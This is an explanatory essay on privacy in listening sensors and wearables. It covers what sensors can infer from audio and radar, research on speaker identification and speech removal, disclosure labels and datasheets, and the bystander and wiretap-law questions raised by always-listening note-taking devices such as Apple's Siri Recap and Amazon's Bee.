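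Full disclosure can also do harm, because someone who refuses a fall detector after reading about hackers may later fall and lie on the floor for hours. Companies can reduce this risk by explaining how likely a problem is and what the device is good for. An owner who learns that a speaker accidentally records a few seconds about once a week can make a better decision than one who learns only that it "may sometimes" do so. Omitting the problem would avoid frightening people, but it would also keep those with good reason to refuse the device from making an informed choice.

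In the English clinic, 13 patients said they would rather not be told if the doctor was using an AI scribe, compared with 28 who wanted to know. If someone offered an explanation, the 13 could decline it, but without an offer the 28 couldn't ask about a scribe they didn't know was there.

Time is a more practical difficulty, since a doctor with a few minutes for each patient can't spend most of them explaining data storage. Lawrence and colleagues recommend sending information before the visit and asking for consent again just before the recording starts. They also suggest letting patients allow the scribe for routine appointments but refuse it for sensitive conversations, such as those about mental health. That could suit the 42 patients in their survey who said they would be more likely to censor themselves about sexual health if a scribe was recording.

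Honesty may also help a company keep people's trust for longer, because an owner who learned about accidental triggers on the first day would have less reason to feel deceived when one happened. Khatun and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a provider more after it pointed out its system's flaws. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what Seymour and Such found, since admitting faults could lower trust in a device's competence while raising trust in its maker's integrity. Seymour and Such couldn't test this because their descriptions didn't come from any particular company.

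If the families with the anger detector didn't know that five people would listen to clips from their homes, the team might have lost some of its six households by telling them. But any family that found out afterwards would have good reason to refuse to join another study.

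## What deep learning lets a sensor infer

The team that built the anger detector promised to record only the prosody of people's speech, but the detector inferred their anger from that prosody. An inference is a fact that software derives from a signal that doesn't contain it explicitly. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, has made software much better at inference, so "it does not record you" is less reassuring than it once was. A bedside device could delete every sound within a second and still keep a record that someone coughed all night.

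### Four things a device may keep

A device can keep raw sound, a transcript, numerical features or a conclusion. Suppose a woman with a cold tells her husband, "I'm not going in today," and then coughs while a radio plays in the next room.

The raw sound contains her words, her hoarse voice, the cough, her husband's reply and the radio programme. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) includes background speakers, surrounding conversations and locations among what AI models may reveal from audio. A recording can also reveal more over time, because anyone who still has it in five years can analyse it with better software.

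When a hoarse, coughing employee says "I'm not going in today," a transcript keeps her words but loses the hoarseness and usually the cough. This gives her some protection from software that judges people by their voices. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *HearSay Benchmark* that AI models were much worse at inferring speakers' traits from transcripts than from sound. But the transcript still shows that she is missing work.

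Audio features are numbers that describe a sound, such as how loud it is at each pitch. Some are so detailed that software can rebuild the speech from them. Others reduce a second of sound to a few dozen numbers, which are too few to make out what a person said but may be enough to recognise their voice.

A sensor might log a conclusion such as "07:42, speech, cough", which leaves out a person's words, their voice and any radio playing in the room. A month of such entries would still show how long the person was ill, and coughs at 3am would suggest they were sleeping badly.

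### What others can recover

Chae and Son (2026), in *From Sound to Occupancy*, measured how much an attacker could learn from features and conclusions. They were developing an office sensor that listens for typing, coughs and other signs of people, so that the lights stay on for someone sitting still. In their test, the attacker had the sensor's data and recordings of 40 possible speakers.

| What the sensor sends each second | Words recovered | Speaker identified among 40 |
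|---|---|---|
| 6,400 detailed numbers | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| 128 summary statistics | 0.8% | 97.8% |
| 32 numbers from a neural network | 0.7% | 68.6% |
| Probabilities for 16 kinds of sound | 0.3% | 47.1% |
| The same probabilities, after training to hide identity | 0.1% | 37.5% |

Guessing would identify the speaker 2.5% of the time. A company could truthfully promise that its sensor sends no words and still send enough data to work out who was talking.

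The last two rows are the most surprising, because the sensor sends only its conclusions. But those conclusions are 16 probabilities, and their pattern evidently varies with the voice. A sensor that sent only a single word, such as "cough", would presumably reveal much less.

Hiding one fact can also expose another. When Chae and Son reduced each second to eight numbers, training the network to hide identity lowered identification from 46.6% to 33.6%, but the attacker's accuracy at telling the speaker's sex rose from 66.7% to 85.5%.

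Speakers were easier to identify in the test than they would be in most rooms, because the speech was clean and close to the microphone. But someone spying on a household may have only two or three voices to tell apart. The low figures for words offer limited reassurance, because they show only that this attack failed. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (Nicolaou and Efstratiou, 2026) cites earlier research in which speech recognisers adapted to common audio features made about 44 errors per 100 words, so the recognisers probably recovered much of what people said.

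What a sensor sends also affects what its maker can infer later. If it sends features, the maker can train new software on its servers to detect other things in them, perhaps even in last year's data, without changing the device. If it sends only probabilities for 16 kinds of sound, the maker has to update the device to add another kind.

### How much a voice reveals

Wang and colleagues played 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, to 13 AI models and asked about eight traits of the speakers. The nine open models identified gender correctly 93% of the time on average. Their average accuracy on the other traits was much lower, from 15% for education to 43% for health, although the best model reached 61% for income.

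The commercial models were inconsistent in refusing to answer. GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61% of questions about income but fewer than 2% about gender. Newer models may be better at both inferring and refusing, so these results are a poor guide to what a current assistant would do.

Software built for one kind of inference can be more accurate. *Personal information inference from voice recordings* (Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which software estimated speakers' ages with an average error of 4.7 years and detected intoxication with up to 91% accuracy. The researchers warn that such results come from particular groups and conditions and may not apply elsewhere.

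As with fall alarms, most reports of drunkenness could still be wrong. If 2% of speakers are drunk, software that classifies both drunk and sober speakers with 91% accuracy will wrongly flag about nine sober people for every two drunk people it catches. People may therefore have as much reason to fear a wrong inference as a correct one.

### What people know about voice analysis

Kröger and colleagues surveyed 683 British adults aged 18 to 69 in summer 2020. The sample's mix of ages and genders was similar to the population's. Participants watched a video of under two minutes about what software can infer from a voice, then said whether they had already known about each kind of inference. Nearly half (48.2%) had been at least somewhat aware that a voice could reveal gender and age, but only 18.7% had known that it could reveal physical and mental health.

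On average across the eight kinds of inference, 67.6% of participants had been "not at all" or only "slightly" aware of them. Among participants with a lot of professional experience in computer science, the figure was still 49.4%. True awareness may be lower, because some people probably thought they had already known something after the video explained it.

After the video, 40.7% were quite or very worried about such inferences, and 38.7% were slightly or not at all worried. Inferences about mental health worried people most, with 60.8% quite or very concerned that a company might make them without their knowledge, compared with 31.3% for gender and age. The researchers didn't ask about worry before the video, so the survey can't show how much it rose.

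The researchers asked 349 of the participants how interested they were in voice assistants both before and after the video, and their average fell from 2.47 to 2.11 on a five-point scale. Nearly all of the fall came from the 151 people who had been at least somewhat interested, whose average dropped from 3.97 to 3.20. The other 334 participants, who answered only after the video, were very slightly less interested than the first group had been beforehand. The researchers did not check whether any of these people stopped using their assistants.

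Kröger and colleagues attribute participants' lack of worry largely to gaps in knowledge. That seems fair for people who assumed companies would keep their data anonymous. But those who doubted that software could infer so much from a voice had some reason to, since the models Wang and colleagues tested six years later were still wrong about most traits most of the time. Some participants had also considered the risk and thought the convenience was worth it.

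### Radar in the bedroom

People can usually guess that a microphone might reveal their mood, but they have a harder time guessing what a sensor without a camera or microphone reveals. In *Understanding factors behind IoT privacy*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 162 Americans how comfortable they would be with a camera, a small radar or a wifi router in their bedroom. Participants first saw a picture of each device, then a sample of its data, and finally a list of what software could infer from that data. For the last question, they were asked to assume that no person would see the data itself.

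| Number uncomfortable, out of 162 | Camera | Radar | Wifi router |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the device | 124 | 88 | 18 |
| After seeing sample data | 141 | 71 | not reported |
| After seeing possible inferences | 137 | 117 | 89 |

Most people could make little sense of the radar's data, and seeing it reassured some of them. People became much less comfortable when they learned that software could use the data to infer how many people were in the room, how fast they were breathing, and whether they were praying or kissing. With the camera, seeing the data and learning about the inferences had similar effects, because anyone can see what a picture of two people asleep reveals.

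Singh and colleagues conclude that when people can't read a sensor's data, their view of the sensor depends on what can be inferred from the data. The radar results support this, but everyone saw the three stages in the same order, and the list of inferences described what researchers had managed to infer with radar, not what the two radars shown did. One of those was an ordinary presence sensor. The router result is harder to interpret because its list also included the websites people visited, which has nothing to do with using radio to sense bodies.

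When participants knew nothing about a device's data, they judged the device by its appearance. Eighty-three were uncomfortable with a wifi router that looked like a camera, and the same number were uncomfortable with one that looked like a microphone. A manufacturer could therefore reassure people by making a radar look like a router, without changing what the radar infers.

### When better models protect privacy

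Deep learning can also reduce what leaves a device through on-device processing, which analyses the signal inside the device instead of sending it raw to a company's servers. Kröger and colleagues recommend doing as much of the analysis on the device as possible. They point out that a mute button can't protect someone who asks for the weather, because the request itself reveals the speaker's accent and hoarseness.

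Nicolaou and Efstratiou describe a project that used microphones in three care homes to assess how residents with dementia walked and how likely they were to fall. Residents and carers were reluctant to consent because the microphones could capture conversations. The system stopped recording whenever it detected speech, so a radio could make it miss much of the day.

One neural network removes speech from audio and keeps the other sounds. In tests where speech was somewhat louder than the background, a speech recogniser got 89.0% of the words before removal and 5.2% afterwards, with about 2.2% expected by chance. Removing speech also made it easier to recognise what people were doing, raising scores from 0.23 to 0.57 on one set of sounds and from 0.18 to 0.66 on another, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that protecting privacy doesn't always make a sensor less useful.

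But the network didn't completely hide who was speaking, and Nicolaou and Efstratiou didn't test it against an attacker who had trained software on the processed sound. They also deliberately kept the sounds of people's routines. The processing might satisfy a resident who worries about being overheard, but it wouldn't satisfy one who doesn't want staff to know how often she gets up at night.

Developers may also need fewer recordings from people's homes. Nicolaou and Efstratiou trained their network on artificial mixtures of public recordings, so they didn't have to collect residents' conversations. Chae and Son used loudness records from six homes to test software that learned mostly from unlabelled data. With one labelled day from each training home, it beat simpler methods at detecting whether anyone was home, but its accuracy was only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

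Some detectors still need sounds from real homes, which few families would want strangers to hear. In *The Sounds of Home*, Bibbó, Deacon and colleagues (2024) published 1,342 hours of audio from seven Belgian homes after removing the speech. Eight people aged 55 to 80 had recorders in their homes for a week, usually in the living room and kitchen. If software estimated at least a 20% chance that a stretch of audio contained speech, singing or music, it replaced that stretch and a second on either side with near silence. A second model repeated the check, and the team erased the original recordings.

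Other researchers can now develop household sound detectors without hearing these people's conversations. However, the dataset has several limits:

- The participants were healthy, so it may contain few of the sounds that matter most in care.
- The recorders usually ran from 8am to 9pm and missed the night.
- The software removed music as well as speech.
- Nobody had yet labelled the sounds by hand, which developers need in order to measure a detector's errors.

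The team checked the removal by listening, but didn't report trying to recover speech with software. The silent stretches also show roughly when people were talking or playing music. Removing speech after recording is a weaker protection than removing it inside the device, because participants had to let the team record everything and then rely on it to keep the originals safe and erase them.

*CLEAR* (2026) proposes that a device check its own speech removal by running several speech recognisers on the altered sound. If their transcripts match, some speech has probably survived and the device can remove more. Differing transcripts are weaker evidence that the speech is gone, because a better recogniser might still succeed. Even perfect speech removal would leave other clues. *FeatureSense* (2025) selects audio features that reveal less about the speaker, but these could still leak information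 about the speaker's surroundings.

On-device processing also doesn't limit the conclusions a device sends. If the anger detector had analyzed everything inside the home and sent only the word "angry", the family's voices would have been safer, but someone else would still have known about the quarrel.

### What a designer has to disclose

Someone deciding whether to accept a sensor needs to know what it senses, what it infers, what it keeps and where, how often it is wrong, and whether an update can change any of this. A short answer for a hypothetical cough detector could be: "The microphone listens all night for coughs. The device keeps the time of each cough for 30 days and sends your doctor a nightly total. It deletes all other sound within a second. It wrongly counts about two coughs a night. We will ask you before an update adds anything else."

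Deciding which inferences to list is harder. If a company lists everything researchers have inferred with radar, people may refuse a harmless presence sensor. If it lists only what the product infers today, the list may be out of date after the next update. The cough notice addresses this by describing what the product infers now and including a promise to ask before anything changes.

Device labels could make such facts easier to compare. In one experiment, buyers offered more money for products whose labels showed better privacy practices. The main American scheme is the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates wireless devices. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) describes a mark with a QR code linking to a public registry of security information.

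Shoppers are still waiting for products with the Cyber Trust Mark. UL Solutions, which led the scheme's administration, withdrew in December 2025 (FCC, 2026). In October 2026, an FCC commissioner hoped that labelled products would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026). The FCC is also considering requiring manufacturers to renew their certification every three years, with more frequent checks for products such as baby monitors and security cameras. The public can comment until 23 December (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026).

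A more detailed proposal builds on the engineering datasheet, which lists a component's power needs, limits and performance. *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022) argued that datasheets for sensors with built-in AI should also describe the model, its training data and its accuracy in realistic conditions. In *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023), Stewart, Warden and colleagues wrote a template and completed it for two sensors that detect whether a person is in view. These datasheets still seem to be a research proposal that no regulator requires.

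| What someone needs to know | Cyber Trust Mark | Proposed datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| What the device senses and infers | Not its purpose | Describes the sensor and its model |
| What it keeps and shares | Covers security, not what the company chooses to collect | Has a privacy and security section |
| How often it is wrong | Not its purpose | Reports tests of the whole device |
| What updates may change | Shows how long security support lasts | Would need a new edition |

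A speaker could therefore earn the Cyber Trust Mark for being hard to hack even if its maker inferred the owner's mood from every command. The datasheet would be more informative, but few shoppers would read it. Journalists and independent testers are more likely to read it, and they could check the claims and warn everyone else.

A2R Lab's *ml sensors*, which supports the datasheet, also argues that limiting a sensor's output helps to stop anyone extracting information beyond its function. This is plausible for a sensor that reports only whether someone is present. But Chae and Son's 16 probabilities were also a limited output, and they still identified speakers far more often than chance. A datasheet should therefore report what testers recovered from the output, as well as what the designers meant it to contain.

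Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that updates make it hard to keep track of what a device does. A datasheet is accurate for the software version tested, and a product could go through many versions before a three-year certificate expires. The hardware sets some limits, since no update can make a pressure mat take photographs. But if someone buys a radar to switch on the lights, an update might let it measure their breathing rate too.

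## Wearables that listen all day and the people around them

Smart speakers usually record private conversations only when something has gone wrong, but in autumn 2026 Apple and Amazon launched features and devices that are meant to pick up conversations and turn them into notes, all day if the wearer likes. The wearer has chosen this and can turn it off, but people talking nearby have not agreed to it and may not know it is happening.

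### How the Apple Watch takes notes

Apple's Live Rewind and Siri Recap features work only on the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. Both were still in beta testing in early December 2026, and both are off until the owner turns them on.

Live Rewind lets the wearer catch something they missed. According to Apple, pressing the watch's crown twice shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. All the speech recognition happens on the watch and its paired iPhone. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it, which sends it to Apple's servers. To show words spoken before the crown was pressed, the watch must already be holding the sound in a buffer, much as an Echo does while it waits for its wake word.

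Siri Recap doesn't need a button press for each conversation. The wearer turns it on by hand or sets a schedule, such as "only at work", and it then takes notes in four steps:

1. The watch encrypts the speech it detects and sends it to the iPhone.
2. A sealed-off part of the phone's chip decrypts the speech, transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length, removing filler words and signs of tone.
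3. The phone sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers that outsiders can inspect.
4. A language model there writes a short summary and sends it back to the phone and watch.

The chip deletes the audio after processing it, and neither Apple nor the wearer can play it back. Wearers can set the summaries to be deleted automatically after up to seven days, but they can also save them or export them to other apps, where a copy would presumably stay.

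Apple says that Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript". The wearer never receives one, but the phone makes one, and its main points go to the server. Deleting the audio protects people's voices from later analysis but does much less for someone worried about what they said.

### Amazon's Bee

In October, Amazon (2026) announced two devices from Bee, a company it had acquired. The Bee Frontier is a band worn on the wrist or clothing, and the Bee Eclipse attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. Both turn conversations into summaries and to-do lists. Rao (2026) reports in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* that the Frontier went on sale immediately but that Amazon gave no release date for the Eclipse.

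Amazon states that Bee processes audio "in real time" and then deletes it. Amazon said the earlier Bee started or stopped with one press of a button, and that customers could delete their transcripts and summaries at any time. The earlier Bee therefore kept transcripts as well as summaries, so deleting the audio gave less protection than it does on the Apple Watch.

| | Live Rewind | Siri Recap | Bee |
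|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Two presses, each time | By hand or on a schedule | One press (earlier model) |
| What the wearer gets | The last 15 seconds, word for word | Short summaries | Summaries and to-do lists |
| What happens to the audio | Deleted after processing | Deleted after processing | Deleted after processing |
| What can remain | Text the wearer saves | Summaries, for up to seven days or until deleted | Transcripts and summaries (earlier model) |
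| Signal to people nearby | A chime and an animation | None described by Apple | A green light (earlier model) |

Customers can also connect Bee to Amazon's shop for "personalized shopping". This option may do openly something close to what many people suspect their phones of doing in secret. If someone mentions a tent over lunch to a friend with a connected Bee, the friend might reasonably expect to see tents the next time they shop, but only the friend has agreed to this.

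### The café test

The reporter Joseph Cox wore an Apple Watch Series 12 for several days. *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes his chat with a café barista who had no idea that the watch was transcribing them. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared on his watch and phone, including the barista's method of getting a copy of *Grand Theft Auto VI* for less than the usual price.

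The watch then picked up other people's conversations. While Cox sat typing in a corner, the barista talked to customers about their holiday plans and what some friends had done while drunk. Siri summarised this too, including the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox hadn't been listening and learned these details only from his watch.

The watch also picked up people at home. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026), an account of the same tests, reports that it summarised a therapy session attended by Cox's partner and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. The partner read the therapy summary and said it was inaccurate, and Cox found mistakes in other summaries.

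Cox was one person testing beta software with Siri Recap set to listen all day, so the test can't show how often the watch summarises strangers. Apple may also improve the feature before its general release. But Cox didn't have to trick the watch or use it in an unusual place, since plenty of people sit in cafés near someone who talks all day.

### Why the watch can't tell whose conversation it is

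Apple tried to keep strangers' conversations out of Siri Recap. The feature is supposed to summarise the conversation the wearer can hear best, and to favour conversations the wearer takes part in over those of passers-by. It tells them apart using signals such as how long people speak and how clearly the watch picks up their voices.

These signals should work quite well on a busy pavement, where each passer-by is audible for a few seconds. They work badly on a barista, who stands in one place and speaks loudly enough for customers to hear. Apple also wants Siri Recap to summarise a lecture if the wearer is sitting in an otherwise quiet room. A watch probably picks up much the same audio when a silent student listens to a lecturer as when a silent reporter ignores a barista.

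If the watch learned its wearer's voice, as iPhones already did for "Hey Siri", it could assume that a conversation belonged to someone else when the wearer hadn't spoken for several minutes. But *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026), citing a review by Victoria Song of The Verge, reports that Siri Recap doesn't train on the wearer's voice, in order to protect privacy. Song found that Siri therefore has much more trouble telling when the wearer is having a conversation. Her watch summarised TikTok videos she was watching and made them sound like part of her life.

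Apple's decision not to collect a sample of the wearer's voice was meant to protect privacy, but it makes it harder to leave other people out. Collecting one would probably have been better for the people in the café. The sample would be one more piece of sensitive data about the wearer, though it could stay on the phone.

If Siri Recap learned the wearer's voice, that would deal with the complaint that seems hardest to answer, that the watch took notes for someone who wasn't even listening. But it would have to ignore lectures or ask the wearer to turn it on for them, and it would still have summarised the barista's chat with Cox, because Cox was in it.

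Apple's refusal to identify speakers involves a similar trade-off. Siri Recap doesn't label anyone, even as "Speaker A" or "Speaker B", though a name mentioned in conversation may appear in the summary. This protects strangers, whom the wearer couldn't name anyway, much more than it protects the wearer's partner or colleagues, because the wearer can usually work out who said what from the time and place. It may also cause errors, since a summary that doesn't distinguish speakers can easily attribute one person's plans to another.

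### What a bystander can do

Bystanders didn't buy the watch, so nobody has shown them its privacy page, and they can't change its schedule or open the app to see what it has written about them. Whittaker (2026), in *Watch what you say*, points out that Apple hasn't explained how people can opt out of being included in its customers' notes. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Whittaker that companies increasingly treat privacy as a personal responsibility, although it has always depended on other people too.

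Someone who dislikes smart speakers can refuse to buy one and will mostly avoid them, except in other people's homes. Refusing to buy a listening watch achieves much less. If a share *p* of people wear one that is switched on, and *n* other people are within earshot, the chance that at least one of them is wearing one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even a fairly unpopular wearable that listens all day could be hard to avoid in a café. If one person in 100 wears such a device, the chance that at least one of ten people in earshot has one on is about 10%. If five in 100 do, the chance is about 40%. These shares are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that wearers are spread out at random.

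A bystander also has no way to correct a mistake. Suppose the watch picks up a man saying "I'd never hit him" and the summary records it as a threat. Apple stresses that no recording exists for anyone to request. This usually protects people who were overheard, but here it would leave the man with only his word to dispute the summary. Siri Recap tries to leave out hateful language, financial details and some personal identifiers, but evidently not family, drinking or therapy.

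Camera glasses raise some of the same problems. Whittaker writes that glasses made by companies such as Meta and Snap have "supercharged" abuse and harassment by letting people film others without consent. But a camera records only what the wearer faces, so people can turn away or leave its view, whereas a microphone picks up the person at the next table and even someone on the phone in another room.

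### Chimes and lights

Bystanders who can't control a device could at least be told that it is on. Live Rewind plays a chime, even when the watch is on silent, and shows a full-screen animation. Apple says this is to alert people nearby.

The watch chimes just before it shows what people have already said, which is too late for them to choose their words. The chime could still deter a wearer from using Live Rewind secretly. But according to Bot Mutiny, Cox found that people sometimes didn't hear it mid-conversation, and he couldn't hear it himself in one café.

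Apple says Siri Recap notifies the wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops. It listens for longer than the other features, but it is the only one for which Apple describes no signal to anyone else. There may be no chime because one every few minutes would be too annoying, though a small light would be less so.

The earlier Bee had a green light, but BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* described it as hard to see at first, especially on the wrist. The article also mentioned a feature that automatically stopped recording after 15 minutes, but said it was unclear whether this would work if people nearby kept talking.

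One reporter's tests and one reviewer's remark aren't enough to establish how many bystanders notice these signals. Researchers would have to seat people opposite someone wearing the device and ask them afterwards whether it was recording. Bystanders also need to know what the signal means. The client who looked uneasy near an Echo had evidently recognised its lights, but a green dot on a stranger's wristband could just as well be a pulse sensor. Lights also can't warn people who are blind or in the next room.

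Asking people first, as doctors generally do before they switch on an AI scribe, is more reliable. Siri Recap's wearer can do something similar by turning it on by hand for a single meeting, telling everyone, and turning it off afterward. This would give up the main attraction of constant listening, which is not having to decide beforehand which conversations will matter.

Software could also ask for consent. The Limitless, an earlier wearable recorder, had a "consent mode" for new voices. In Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*, Irina Raicu, the university's director of internet ethics, objected that this mode was reportedly off by default. To detect a new voice, such a device has to compare voices, which Siri Recap avoids. Protecting bystanders this way would again require the device to gather a little more information about who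 is speaking.

### Whether taking notes counts as interception

Under US federal law and in most states, one participant's consent is enough to record a conversation, so people can generally record their own. In all-party consent states, such as California, everyone in a private conversation has to agree.

In states where only one party to a conversation has to consent to a recording, wearers can usually record conversations they take part in, but they can't consent on behalf of strangers talking to each other nearby.

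| What the watch picks up | One-party consent | All-party consent |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer talking to the barista | The wearer's consent is enough | The barista must agree too, if the conversation counts as private |
| The barista talking to another customer | Neither speaker has agreed | Neither speaker has agreed |
| A partner's therapy session in another room | Nobody taking part has agreed | Nobody taking part has agreed |

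The last two rows may still have different outcomes, because these laws generally protect only people who can reasonably expect privacy. Someone in a therapy session at home has a very strong claim to privacy. Customers chatting across a café counter have a less clear claim. They accept that a stranger may overhear them, but they probably don't expect the stranger to leave with a written summary of what everyone said.

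Weinstein (2026), in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio*, thinks the watch's audio feature looks legally problematic in many states. Apple would presumably respond that the watch doesn't record anything. Weinstein noticed that Apple takes great care in its privacy paper to say that the devices only "process" audio, and that the paper never uses the word "legal".

A wearable that processes speech without recording it may still violate the federal Wiretap Act. The Act defines interception as the "acquisition of the contents" of a communication with a device, and doesn't require anyone to keep the sound. "Contents" includes any information about the meaning of what someone said, so a summary would probably count. California's law on private conversations covers eavesdropping with an electronic device as well as recording.

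Apple could reply that no person hears the speech and that the chip deletes it almost at once. That argument is stronger for a watch that listens for a smoke alarm and discards everything else than for one that gives its wearer notes on what people said. The wearer also has a defence, because the federal law applies only to intentional interception, and Cox didn't mean to collect anyone's holiday plans. That defence would probably be weaker for someone who knew the watch was collecting other people's speech and left it on.

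No court seems to have decided how these laws apply to Siri Recap, but officials have begun to look at it, which does not mean they have found that anyone broke the law. *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026) reports that New Hampshire's Department of Justice confirmed it was reviewing the features and had contacted Apple. The Illinois attorney general's office invited people who may be affected to file complaints. The consumer group Public Citizen also raised the features at a meeting of around 80 state lawmakers and staff.

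### The makers' reply

Apple compares a recap to the notes someone might take after a conversation. People have always been free to take such notes, and most people would think it odd to need permission. On this view, the watch only saves the wearer effort, and is more private than a voice recorder because it keeps no sound.

The comparison to written notes works only for conversations the wearer would have remembered. Cox couldn't have written notes on what the barista's other customers said, because he never heard them. Effort also limits how much people write down. Em, a privacy activist, made this point to Whittaker, saying that the technology "normalizes it happening at all time and in every context".

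Apple also asks wearers to consider the people around them when conversations might be private or sensitive. This is good advice, but bystanders depend on each wearer to follow it.

The makers have a stronger case when they talk about people who need help. Someone who is hard of hearing could use Live Rewind to read a sentence they missed instead of asking for it again. The same watches can also recognise sirens, alarms and doorbells without needing to take notes on anyone's conversation, and Apple says this is especially useful for deaf people. Someone with a poor memory could check in the evening what their daughter said about Thursday's appointment.

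Memory is the harder case, because people who can't remember a conversation are also the least able to spot a mistake in the summary. Cox's partner knew that the account of the therapy session was wrong, but a man who had forgotten his daughter's visit might miss an error and turn up on the wrong day. Apple warns that recaps may omit important details or get them wrong, and advises people to check anything important with the people involved. This man would have to phone his daughter, though the recap might remind him to call.

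He could also ask his daughter for consent much more easily than a café full of strangers. Many of the benefits come from conversations with family, carers and doctors, who could agree in advance. A version that listened only to people who had agreed would avoid most of the objections while still providing most of the help, but it would have to recognise their voices.

### Whether people will want them

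Several early reviewers questioned Siri Recap's usefulness more than they objected to it. AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026) found clear privacy boundaries but little use for it after a day. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks that the privacy safeguards limited its usefulness. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple Watch's Siri Recap and Live Rewind AI features* (2026), Bloomberg's review also found that the features added little practical value.

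At least one reviewer has been more positive about Bee. Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, called it "pretty amazing" for a device that costs $75, and liked that it has only one button. If people adopt devices mainly because they are useful, Bee could do better than Siri Recap even though Apple promises more privacy. But reviewers try new gadgets for a living, so the opinions of a handful of them are weak evidence of what everyone else will do.

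Apple Watch sales won't settle whether people accept wearables that listen all day, because people also buy the watch to track their health or tell the time. The share of owners who turn on Siri Recap and still use it six months later would be much better evidence. Bee's sales will be easier to interpret, since it mainly takes notes on conversations.

Uptake figures would count only the wearers. When people refuse a smart speaker because they fear it will record them, its maker loses a sale. A café customer who objects to a stranger's watch isn't the buyer, so Apple loses nothing unless the objection reaches the wearer, an employer who bans the watches at work, or a regulator. Uptake could therefore be high even if most of the people whose words end up in the watch's summaries would have refused if asked.
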